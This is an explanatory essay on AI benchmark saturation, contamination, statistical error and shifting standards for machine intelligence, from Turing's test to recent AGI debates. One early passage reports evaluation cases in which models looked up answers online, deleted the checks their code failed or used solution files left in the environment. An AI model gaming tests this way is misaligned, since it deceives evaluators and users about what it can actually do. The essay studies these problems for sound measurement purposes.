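# Benchmark saturation, adversarial tests and moving goalposts in claims about AI capability

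## What do benchmark scores measure, and what is a moved goalpost?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks may be arithmetic problems, photographs to label, bugs to fix in software or questions from a medical exam. Benchmarking took shape in the late 1980s at DARPA, the US military's research agency. After years of funding AI researchers who delivered much less than they promised, DARPA gave them concrete problems and shared data, then scored their programs on data that had not been used to develop them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how the practice spread from funding decisions to all of machine learning, and then to other sciences.

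Benchmark results now influence decisions about which models to release and how to regulate them. The best systems reach top scores on many tests within months of the tests' publication, and people disagree about whether this shows that a system has acquired an ability or that its makers have fitted it to the test. Each side also accuses the other of moving the goalposts, and both disputes depend on what a score is evidence for.

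### How a benchmark is built and scored

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is what the designers want to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task, which stands in for the phenomenon, is to give a short answer to each word problem. The metric is the share of answers that exactly match the official ones. Many language-model benchmarks work in roughly this way. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring.

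A benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. GSM8K's designers gave their model a calculator, and a model without one could score lower through multiplication errors alone. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance on a test, such as rewording the instructions or allowing more computation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of ten governments' AI institutes, warns that too little elicitation hides abilities a model has. It also warns that evaluators inflate the result when they tune their elicitation on the same questions they report, and counts this among the most common and most serious mistakes.

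A score can also misrepresent what a model did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a model that failed a task as written although it had found a better solution for the user. The opposite error, in which a model passes without solving the task itself, is more worrying. NAAIMES lists models that searched for the answers online, removed the checks their code was failing, or found solution files left in the test environment.

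### From the score to new questions of the same kind

Even a sound record of test results does not by itself establish a capability claim, which is that a system can do a kind of task in general, beyond the items in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the reasoning from score to capability into three inferences: generalization, from the score to new questions of the same kind; extrapolation, from there to other tests of the same ability; and conceptualization, from the tests to the ability itself. Each inference needs its own assumptions, and evidence for one does not make up for a failure in another.

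Generalization is the best understood, because it is a problem in statistics. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a safe guide to generalized accuracy if the questions are a fair random sample of their kind, there are enough of them, and the model was developed independently of them.

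How many are enough? A test is a sample, so a score carries sampling error, the luck of which questions happened to be in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. For a score $s$, written as a fraction, on $n$ unrelated right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

If model A gets 190 of 200 test questions right (95%) and model B gets 188 (94%), the standard errors of their scores are about 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, so A's lead is 1 point, give or take 4.5. The result is consistent with anything from A being 5.5 points better to B being 3.5 points better.

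Comparing the two models question by question is more sensitive, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. But even in the most favourable case for A, where it solved everything B solved and two questions more, the gap is 1.4 standard errors, short of 1.96. By the simpler formula, a one-point gap at this level would need a test of about 4,000 questions to reach that threshold.

Real tests are often noisier than this because their questions come in groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other are not statistically significant. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed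 came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

More questions reduce sampling error but don't correct for a model's dependence on the test. The clearest example of such dependence is contamination, where test items or close variants of them appear in the model's training data. If that data included a web page with a GSM8K problem and its worked solution, the model may reproduce the answer without solving the problem. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over the years, because models do markedly worse on similar, newly written problems.

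Benchmark-specific fitting is broader and covers any score gain that does not carry over to new tasks of the kind the benchmark represents. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of imitation GSM8K problems, and the model might then fail at the same arithmetic in a plumber's invoice. Such fitting can happen without cheating or training on imitations, because a field that spends years keeping the methods that raise one score and dropping the rest will end up with methods that suit that test. A common defence is a held-out test set, whose items evaluators keep from developers.

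### From one test to a capability

Extrapolation is the question of whether a result on one test would recur on another test of the same ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of ImageNet, a set of web photographs that programs had to sort into 1,000 classes. The best error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set using the original method. Established models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their order stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the pictures, rather than to models being fitted to the old test. Newer and more accurate models lost less, they reasoned, and the effect of fitting to an old test should not fade with time. Other image collections gave the same pattern of large drops and stable rankings.

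So a benchmark can rank models well but still be a poor guide to how good any of them is. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul argues that a ranking needs only a reliable test, while a capability claim needs results that hold beyond the kind of question the benchmark uses.

Conceptualization is the least statistical of the three inferences. It depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, contestants in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to handle. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence of skill with awkward numbers. A scoring rule can also reduce a test's validity. ImageNet's rule allowed five guesses per picture. A program that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature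 schnauzer got full marks, while one that named two other kinds of schnauzer and some objects that might well be in the background got none.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws a deeper difficulty from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any set of correct answers fits several descriptions of a model's ability. A model that does well on a law test may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every item in the test, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. Adding another thousand questions of the old type would shrink the sampling error but would not help determine which description is right.

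Even a true capability claim does not establish how well a product will perform. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because the tools looked up real documents before answering, but Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. He argues more generally that two sound studies cannot always be combined into one sound argument. A study of a model answering set questions on its own and a study of memos that lawyers have checked both concern "legal work", but neither study's findings support conclusions about what the other examined.

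### What "saturated" can mean

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and its scores no longer distinguish them. For example, a 500-question test is saturated if the five best models all score between 96% and 97%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both conditions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, and they found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. They call it stagnation when the best models have similar but low scores, which a better model may change.

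Writers define saturation differently, so it helps to check which definition they are using. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated once any model reaches 80%, and 27 of 52 benchmarks met that threshold. A 1,000-question test on which the leading models scored 82%, 88% and 95% would count as saturated by this rule, even though it still ranks those models clearly.

Scores near a benchmark's ceiling can have quite different causes. One possible cause is that the systems have mastered the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that programs must read, current methods reach about 99.87%, and hardly anyone doubts that machines can read such digits. Such mastery is good news, and Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself.

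The test may also be too small to separate systems that do differ. On 200 questions, a model that scores 97% makes 6 mistakes and one that scores 93% makes 14, more than twice as many. By the unpaired formula, the gap is 4 points, give or take 4.3, so an analyst with only the two totals could not rule out luck. The difference could matter a great deal to someone choosing a system to check drug doses.

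The remaining possibility is that developers have fitted their systems to the benchmark, in which case high scores are weak evidence of how the systems will do on new tasks. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, for different systems or different parts of one test. Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler*, argues that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different optimisation histories, and that saturation is therefore evidence about the test's validity as well as a sign that the field needs a harder one. That seems right, because if one developer has trained its model heavily on a test's format and another has not, a score of 96% is weaker evidence of general ability for the first model than for the second.

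### Goalpost shifts

A goalpost shift is a change in the standard for a claim, made by someone who already has a good idea of how systems will perform. They may make the standard harder when a system has met it or is about to, or easier when a system has missed it or is about to. Real cases date back to 1950, but invented ones show the pattern more clearly.

Sceptics move the goalposts when they raise the standard after a program has met it. For example, a critic says in January that a program will understand stories once it can correctly answer 90% of the questions about a set of new short stories. In October a program answers 94% correctly, and the critic now says that understanding means being able to write a story worth reading.

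Promoters lower the standard or redefine its terms. For example, a company might promise an "autonomous bookkeeper" by December, meaning software that closes a month's accounts without human help. In December, an accountant still has to correct one entry in ten. The company announces success anyway, saying that "autonomous" means the accountant sees only the entries the software has flagged.

Evaluators and companies move goalposts by replacing the standard. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 80% on a test of laboratory know-how. When its new model scores 84%, the developer declares the test too easy, adopts a harder one on which the model scores 35%, and releases the model without the safeguards.

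A shift like this can still be fair. The developer's first test may have been too easy, and the critic may have learned in October that answering questions takes less understanding than anyone had thought. Whether the shift is fair depends largely on which inference the critic disputes. If the critic says that the stories were in the program's training data, the dispute is about generalization, and testing the program on new stories would settle it. A critic who says that answering questions was never a measure of understanding is making an objection about conceptualization, and could have made it just as well in January.

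## How have the standards for machine intelligence shifted since 1950?

Researchers and philosophers proposed tests of machine intelligence before the field of AI had a name. Machines have now passed most of the famous tests, but few people have accepted the conclusion that passing was supposed to justify. This is partly because people moved the goalposts. In several of the best-known cases, however, the people who rejected the standard were not the ones who had set it, and in one case nobody had set it.

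### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

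The sample questions show what Turing expected an interrogator to ask. The witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes 30 seconds to add two numbers, getting the answer wrong by 100. Turing conceded that the game was weighted against the machine, which might lose because it thinks very differently from a person. He added that this objection would not matter if a machine played well. On this view, the game can provide strong evidence that a machine thinks but little evidence that it doesn't.

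Turing's paper also contains a forecast that people often mistake for the test itself. He believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure is a prediction about the year 2000, not the test's criterion. Interrogators who are right 65% of the time fulfil the forecast, yet they can still tell machines from people more often than not. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but people still dispute that machines think.

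Turing also replied to what he called "arguments from various disabilities", in which a critic grants that machines can do everything achieved so far but says that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He thought people reached such conclusions by generalizing from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly, built for one purpose and very short of memory. Before any AI programs existed, he also described the main complaint about moving goalposts, which is that showing such a critic a method by which a machine could do X would not make much of an impression, because people think any mechanical method "really rather base".

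### Chess, from Dreyfus to Deep Blue

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Newell and Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He recounted how a ten-year-old had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program, and wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. A newsletter for AI researchers ran the story under a headline that mentioned both his loss and the ten-year-old's win.

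Dreyfus had been describing the programs of 1965, and he later protested that he had not predicted computers would never play chess, though people still tell the story as if he had. He also argued more generally that chess masters see at once which part of the board matters, without counting out moves, and that programmers had no idea how to reproduce this. Mac Hack's win over one amateur had little bearing on this argument.

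In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought programs that strong would be "programs of general intelligence", and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, and critics dismissed it as brute force. Douglas Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess in February 1996, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He said one can "bypass deep thinking in playing chess", much as one can fly without flapping wings.

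Hofstadter changed his standard after Deep Blue's victory, as an honest person should have. His prediction rested on the belief that only a general intelligence could play chess supremely well, and Deep Blue showed that belief to be false. To keep it, he would have had to insist that Deep Blue had a general intelligence.

### Go and the Winograd schemas

After a computer beat Kasparov at chess in May 1997, attention turned to Go, where a player has far more moves to choose from and brute force helps much less. That July, the science writer George Johnson reported in the *New York Times* that the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. Johnson wrote that such a victory would be a sign of artificial intelligence becoming as good as the real thing.

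Nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained neural networks on human games and then on games the program played against itself, and combined them with a search through possible moves. Johnson returned to the subject the next month, under the headline "To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army". The point about the army was fair, but it was equally true of Deep Blue, and anyone could have foreseen in 1997 that a champion Go program would be built by a large team.

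The Winograd Schema Challenge was a more deliberate attempt to fix a standard in advance. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as an improvement on Turing's test, which he thought rewarded trickery, and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Any adult can answer at once, apparently by picturing the objects. The designers chose sentences that they thought a program could not easily resolve from statistics about which words occur together, and they argued that a machine that answered a series of them correctly would very probably be thinking in the full sense.

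At the only formal Winograd Schema Challenge contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019 several language models, further trained on such questions, were scoring above 90%. They had learned from statistics about words, on a scale the designers had not anticipated. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis and Morgenstern, with Vid Kocijan and others, accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that the machines had acquired common sense by doing so.

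Two of the three people who had set the standard withdrew it after machines met it. They did so openly and could name the assumption that had failed. But their case is more awkward than Hofstadter's, because they had designed the test specifically to exclude the kind of system that beat it. A critic could reasonably ask whether statistical learning was stronger than they had supposed, rather than the test being weak, though both may be true. Test designers have kept trying to close such gaps, most visibly with the ARC-AGI series of visual puzzles.

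### The "AI effect" and the case against it

The AI effect is the habit of withdrawing credit from machines once they succeed. Most discussion of it relies on three quotations, which describe slightly different things.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said, "that's not thinking". The quotation is well attested. She describes the critics as a group and does not suggest that the same people had earlier promised to be impressed.

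In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line now known as Tesler's theorem, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later objected that he had actually said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The wording of the popular version has kept changing, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* gives it as "AI is anything that has not been done yet".

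John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is supposed to have complained that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more. The remark is usually traced to colleagues who repeated it in print after his death in 2011, not to anything he published.

McCarthy's line and the popular form of Tesler's are about what people call AI. Speech recognition and the reading of printed text were once AI research and became ordinary engineering without anyone having to change their mind about intelligence. McCorduck's sentence and Tesler's own version are about intelligence itself, and only these support the accusation that the goalposts have moved.

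The opposing view, which McCarthy himself held, is that the tests were poor proxies for intelligence and that people discovered this by solving them. In a 1997 review of a book on Deep Blue for *Science*, he recalled a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the fruit fly of AI, a simple organism for studying something general. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. This would have produced some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies". He had wanted chess programs to reveal how a player manages with so little calculation, but the field had pursued tournament wins by using more and more calculation.

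Of Freiesleben and Zezulka's three inferences, this objection challenges conceptualization, the step from the test to the ability. The objection is strong when the winning method shows something specific about the task, as Deep Blue's did by showing how far search alone could go in chess. It is much weaker when the critic would have said the same about any method, which is the attitude Turing described.

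### The imitation game, actually played

For most of the Turing test's history, no machine came close to passing it, and the argument about what a pass would mean stayed theoretical. That has changed, largely through the work of Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began running the test at the University of California San Diego.

Jones and Bergen's early experiments were two-party tests, in which an interrogator talked to a single witness and then judged whether it was human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games with its best-performing prompt, while real people did so in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. The low figures for people reflect a weakness of the design, since an interrogator who suspects everyone will call many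 humans machines, while one who trusts everyone will pass any machine.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, removed that problem by having each interrogator message a person and a machine side by side and pick the human. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 five-minute games. Some models received only the rules, some background facts and the goal of seeming human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. A separate run of 396 fifteen-minute games used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

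| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not run |
| GPT-5 with persona | not run | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not run |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not run |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not run |

Interrogators who could not tell the human from the machine would pick the machine as the human half the time. With the persona, all three newer models reached that level, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 far more often than the actual human. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fell short of 50%, but interrogators still identified them correctly only 64% and 62% of the time, below the 70% maximum in Turing's forecast. The models met that forecast comfortably, about 25 years later than he predicted.

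Other trials with looser designs produced similar results. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players facing a bot identified it only 60% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, but only 36 participants completed the experiment.

Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined. Small talk was the most common strategy, and the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts were most often about style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Turing had anticipated a little of this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid detection.

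Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, and that in 1950 a lack of intelligence was merely the biggest obstacle to a machine seeming human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the passes force people to "rethink what it measures". Their doubts about the test predate those passes, since the abstract of their 2023 paper, written when GPT-4 was still falling short, already mentioned its "known limitations as a test of intelligence".

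Other researchers have been even less interested. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that models routinely pass the Turing test in casual settings and that few researchers regard this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the whole line of work a parlour trick. She grants that in 1950 a machine that could hold an open conversation would have seemed very good evidence of thought. But she dates the discovery that it isn't to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, which kept a conversation going by swapping pronouns and reacting to keywords. Her objection therefore predates the recent models' success by decades. The new results give it some support, since ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, but they also limit it, because ELIZA lost to real people more than three-quarters of the time and the persona models did not.

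### Is it already here?

The current dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that people infer understanding in one another from behaviour, and that the same should go for machines. They argue that perfection cannot be a requirement, because no human knows everything or is free of false memories. Erika Johnson, who summarized their essay for the University of California, describes three increasingly demanding levels of evidence: ordinary conversation of the kind Turing's test requires, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary discovery, which few humans manage. Chen and colleagues hold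 that models had already reached the first two levels, and that critics who insist on the third are asking more of machines than they ask of people.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have themselves changed the standard. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Later writers, they say, diluted this into good results on benchmarks, some of which developers train for directly. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. When asked to rate news sources, for example, models often reached the same verdicts as people but stayed confident when thin evidence made people hold back. They also discount the proofs that models had found by early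 2026 as recombinations of known techniques, an objection that weakens as models solve harder problems.

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts, but the two never shared a standard that either could have abandoned. One side can cite Turing, who proposed judging by behaviour, and the other can cite Legg and Hutter, who asked for success across a wide range of environments.

No amount of testing would settle the whole disagreement. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the case of an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible input. The table would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone. This seems right as a point about concepts but is weaker as a point about evidence, because no such table could physically exist, and good answers to new questions are therefore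 still some evidence of intelligence. Maudlin himself thinks one should weigh everything known about a system, including how it was built. Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the *Nature* essay, which defines AGI by what humans can do but dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans.

A written definition of AGI helps people argue about what a model can do. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's published definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, applied the same definition and answered that the model could not yet do some useful mental tasks that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

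### OpenAI's changing definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system might meet the second definition but not the first if it reasons better than most people but cannot do most jobs because it cannot work for a month without supervision.

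The definition of AGI also mattered commercially, because under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology once AGI was achieved. Willison (2026) traces the changes to this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents reported in December 2024, the two companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer applies.

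The profit figure was a poor standard for intelligence, because a company could reach it with a very popular product of modest ability and miss it with a brilliant system that was not yet on sale. Its purpose was to settle a contract, but it shows how loosely one organization could define a term that also appeared in its mission statement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has shifted his position on AGI about as much. In January 2025, he answered rumours of a secret breakthrough by writing that OpenAI had not built AGI (Fortune, 2025). That summer, he called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). Later, in a podcast quoted by Windows Central, he proposed that everyone agree AGI had gone "whooshing by", conceded "okay, fine, we built AGIs", and offered a definition of superintelligence as the next goal. He also said "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter had defined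 AGI in 2018. Better models came out between the first remark and the last, so he may have been updating his view in response, but no one can check this without a fixed definition.

Altman also complains that standards have shifted. According to The Decoder, he thinks many people would have accepted GPT-4 or GPT-5 as AGI ten years earlier, but now see a nice little chatbot. He is probably right that many would have, though he does not name anyone who said at the time that such a system would count as AGI.

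### Who moved?

Sorting the nine cases by speaker gives a different picture from the usual one. In four, the same person or organization changed standards: Hofstadter on chess, Davis and Morgenstern on the Winograd schemas, George Johnson on Go (if a change of emphasis counts), and OpenAI and its chief executive on AGI. Hofstadter, Davis and Morgenstern announced the change and named the belief they were giving up. Two more cases involve Dreyfus and McCarthy, neither of whom abandoned a standard he had set.

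In the other three cases, the conflicting claims came from different people. Newell, Shaw and Simon had tied chess to the core of intellect, but other people dismissed Deep Blue. Turing died in 1954 and never withdrew his test. The two sides of the 2026 argument over AGI started from different definitions. A group can therefore seem to move the goalposts without any member changing their mind, because when a machine passes a test, the people who object are those who never believed in that test.

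## When a score rises, how can capability be told apart from fitting to the test?

It is much easier to find out whether a model would score as well on new questions than to settle whether a test measures intelligence. A newer model may score higher because it is more capable, because its developer has fitted it to the benchmark, or because it runs in a better harness. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they write new questions, alter old ones, read the solutions, and look at what models achieve outside benchmarks.

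### Writing the test again

The most direct check is to write a second test by the same method and give it to the same models, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. The models scored lower on the new test, but later work traced much of the drop to the new photographs. Recht's team had matched old and new pictures by how often human workers agreed that a picture fitted its label. Because only a few workers saw each one, some pictures got high agreement by luck and were harder than they looked. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues measured the agreement again and estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

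Researchers at the data company Scale AI took more care to match difficulty in 2024, when they wrote 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, called GSM1k. They asked people to pick out the new problem from a group that also had four old ones. People succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and in several model families the drop appeared at almost every size. The leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorized part of it. GSM8K scores therefore overstated the ability of some developers' models but not others.

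A more recent replication changed the subject matter. In CORE-Bench Hard, an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. Its papers came from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) assembled 19 more tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics. Twelve agents that averaged 94% on a corrected version of the benchmark averaged 91% on the new tasks.

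That is a small loss for a change of field, but 19 tasks make a weak test. Each task is worth 5 points, and a score of 89.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 97%. The team had also written most of the tasks at the same time as the original benchmark. The result is decent evidence that the skill carries over to other fields, but it does not rule out contamination.

### How much of a gain is fitting?

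Suppose an older model scores 60% on an old test and its successor scores 80%. On a fresh test of equal difficulty, the older model again scores 60% but the successor scores 72%. Better ability should raise scores equally on both tests, so about 12 of the 20 points reflect ability and about 8 are specific to the old test. If the developer had already fitted the older model to the old test, the 8 points include only the successor's additional fitting.

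The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. If the scores are independent and each test has 1,000 questions, the benchmark-specific part is 8 points, give or take 5.7. With 200 questions per test, the margin grows to 13 points, so the estimate is consistent with no fitting.

If the fresh test is harder, point gains on the two tests can't be compared directly. One common remedy is to assume that a real improvement multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on both tests. Suppose the older model scores 60% on the old test and 10% on the fresh one, while the newer model scores 80% and 22%. On the fresh test, the odds rise from 10:90 to 22:78, a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying the older model's odds on the old test (60:40) by that factor gives a score of 79%. On that assumption, improved ability explains 19 of the 20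 points gained on the old test, although the gain on the fresh test is only 12 points.

| Fresh test | Older model | Newer model | Benchmark-specific part of the 20-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 60% | 72% | about 8 points |
| Harder | 40% | 52% | about 9 points |
| Much harder | 10% | 22% | about 1 point |

The constant factor is an assumption, and it fails if the hard questions require a skill that the old ones didn't. But using it is far better than subtracting the newer model's score on the fresh test from its score on the old one, which would give 8, 28 and 58 points in the three rows. A report that a model "collapsed" on a new test may be based only on that subtraction.

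### Altering the questions

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the difficulty closer to the original. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Many models lost a few points, while GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, hardly changed. The researchers then added clauses that looked relevant but weren't. In a problem about how many kiwis a boy picked over three days, the added detail was that five were a bit smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five. With such clauses added, GPT-4o's score fell from about 95% to about 63%.

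These two results are evidence of different faults. A model that does worse when only the names and numbers change probably depends on the particular problems, unless the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. But a model can make the kiwi mistake without having seen any of the test. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model can learn from ordinary textbooks to use them all.

Paul generalizes from this difference, predicting that variants that preserve a question's structure should leave the ranking of models intact, while variants that change the structure should make scores collapse. On 264,761 paraphrased questions, rankings within a group of comparable models held, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so at 0.9 about 95% of pairs keep their order. Paraphrases can also reveal differences between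 models that the original questions no longer show. Two models that both scored 100% differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to rewording.

Rankings are less stable when evaluators change the instructions than when they change the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, tested 15 models on the same tasks with prompts that varied in detail. Tau between versions was 0.68 for the overall score, which means that roughly one in six pairs of models changed order, and on one measure models moved by up to ten positions. The scores changed little, but small changes can reorder models whose scores are close.

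Paul's evidence that scores collapse on successor tests is less convincing than the evidence on rankings. One example is the move from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3, where the top score fell from 84.6% to 0.37%, though scores on the newer test have since recovered. The other is a fall from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to 77.8% on its successor, SWE-bench Pro. Both successors were harder as well as different, and a fall of 16 points is hardly a collapse. Paul's underlying advice to match the evidence to the kind of claim is still sound. The Stanford AIMS Lab similarly distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to guide research, and using it as a certificate. A developer who misreads a compass usually wastes only its own training cycle, but a wrong certificate harms the people who relied on it.

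Paraphrases can also help detect contamination. *SPENCE* (2026) reworded questions that models had to turn into database queries, and ranked the versions by their distance from the original. On three older benchmarks, accuracy fell as the wording became less like the original, but on BIRD, a newer benchmark, it mostly did not. Models that had memorized the older questions would produce this pattern, but other differences between the benchmarks could also explain it.

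All such studies risk changing a question's meaning when they alter it. Three experts checked samples of the altered questions in *Brittlebench* (2026) and found some whose logic had changed, for example where a small deletion had removed "of" from a quantity or an edit had split "greater than". They found these faults in only two benchmarks and two kinds of alteration, but a model marked wrong on such a question may have answered it correctly as written. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reduces the problem by changing words and sentence structure separately, so that a bad substitution does not affect the results for reordered sentences.

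### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

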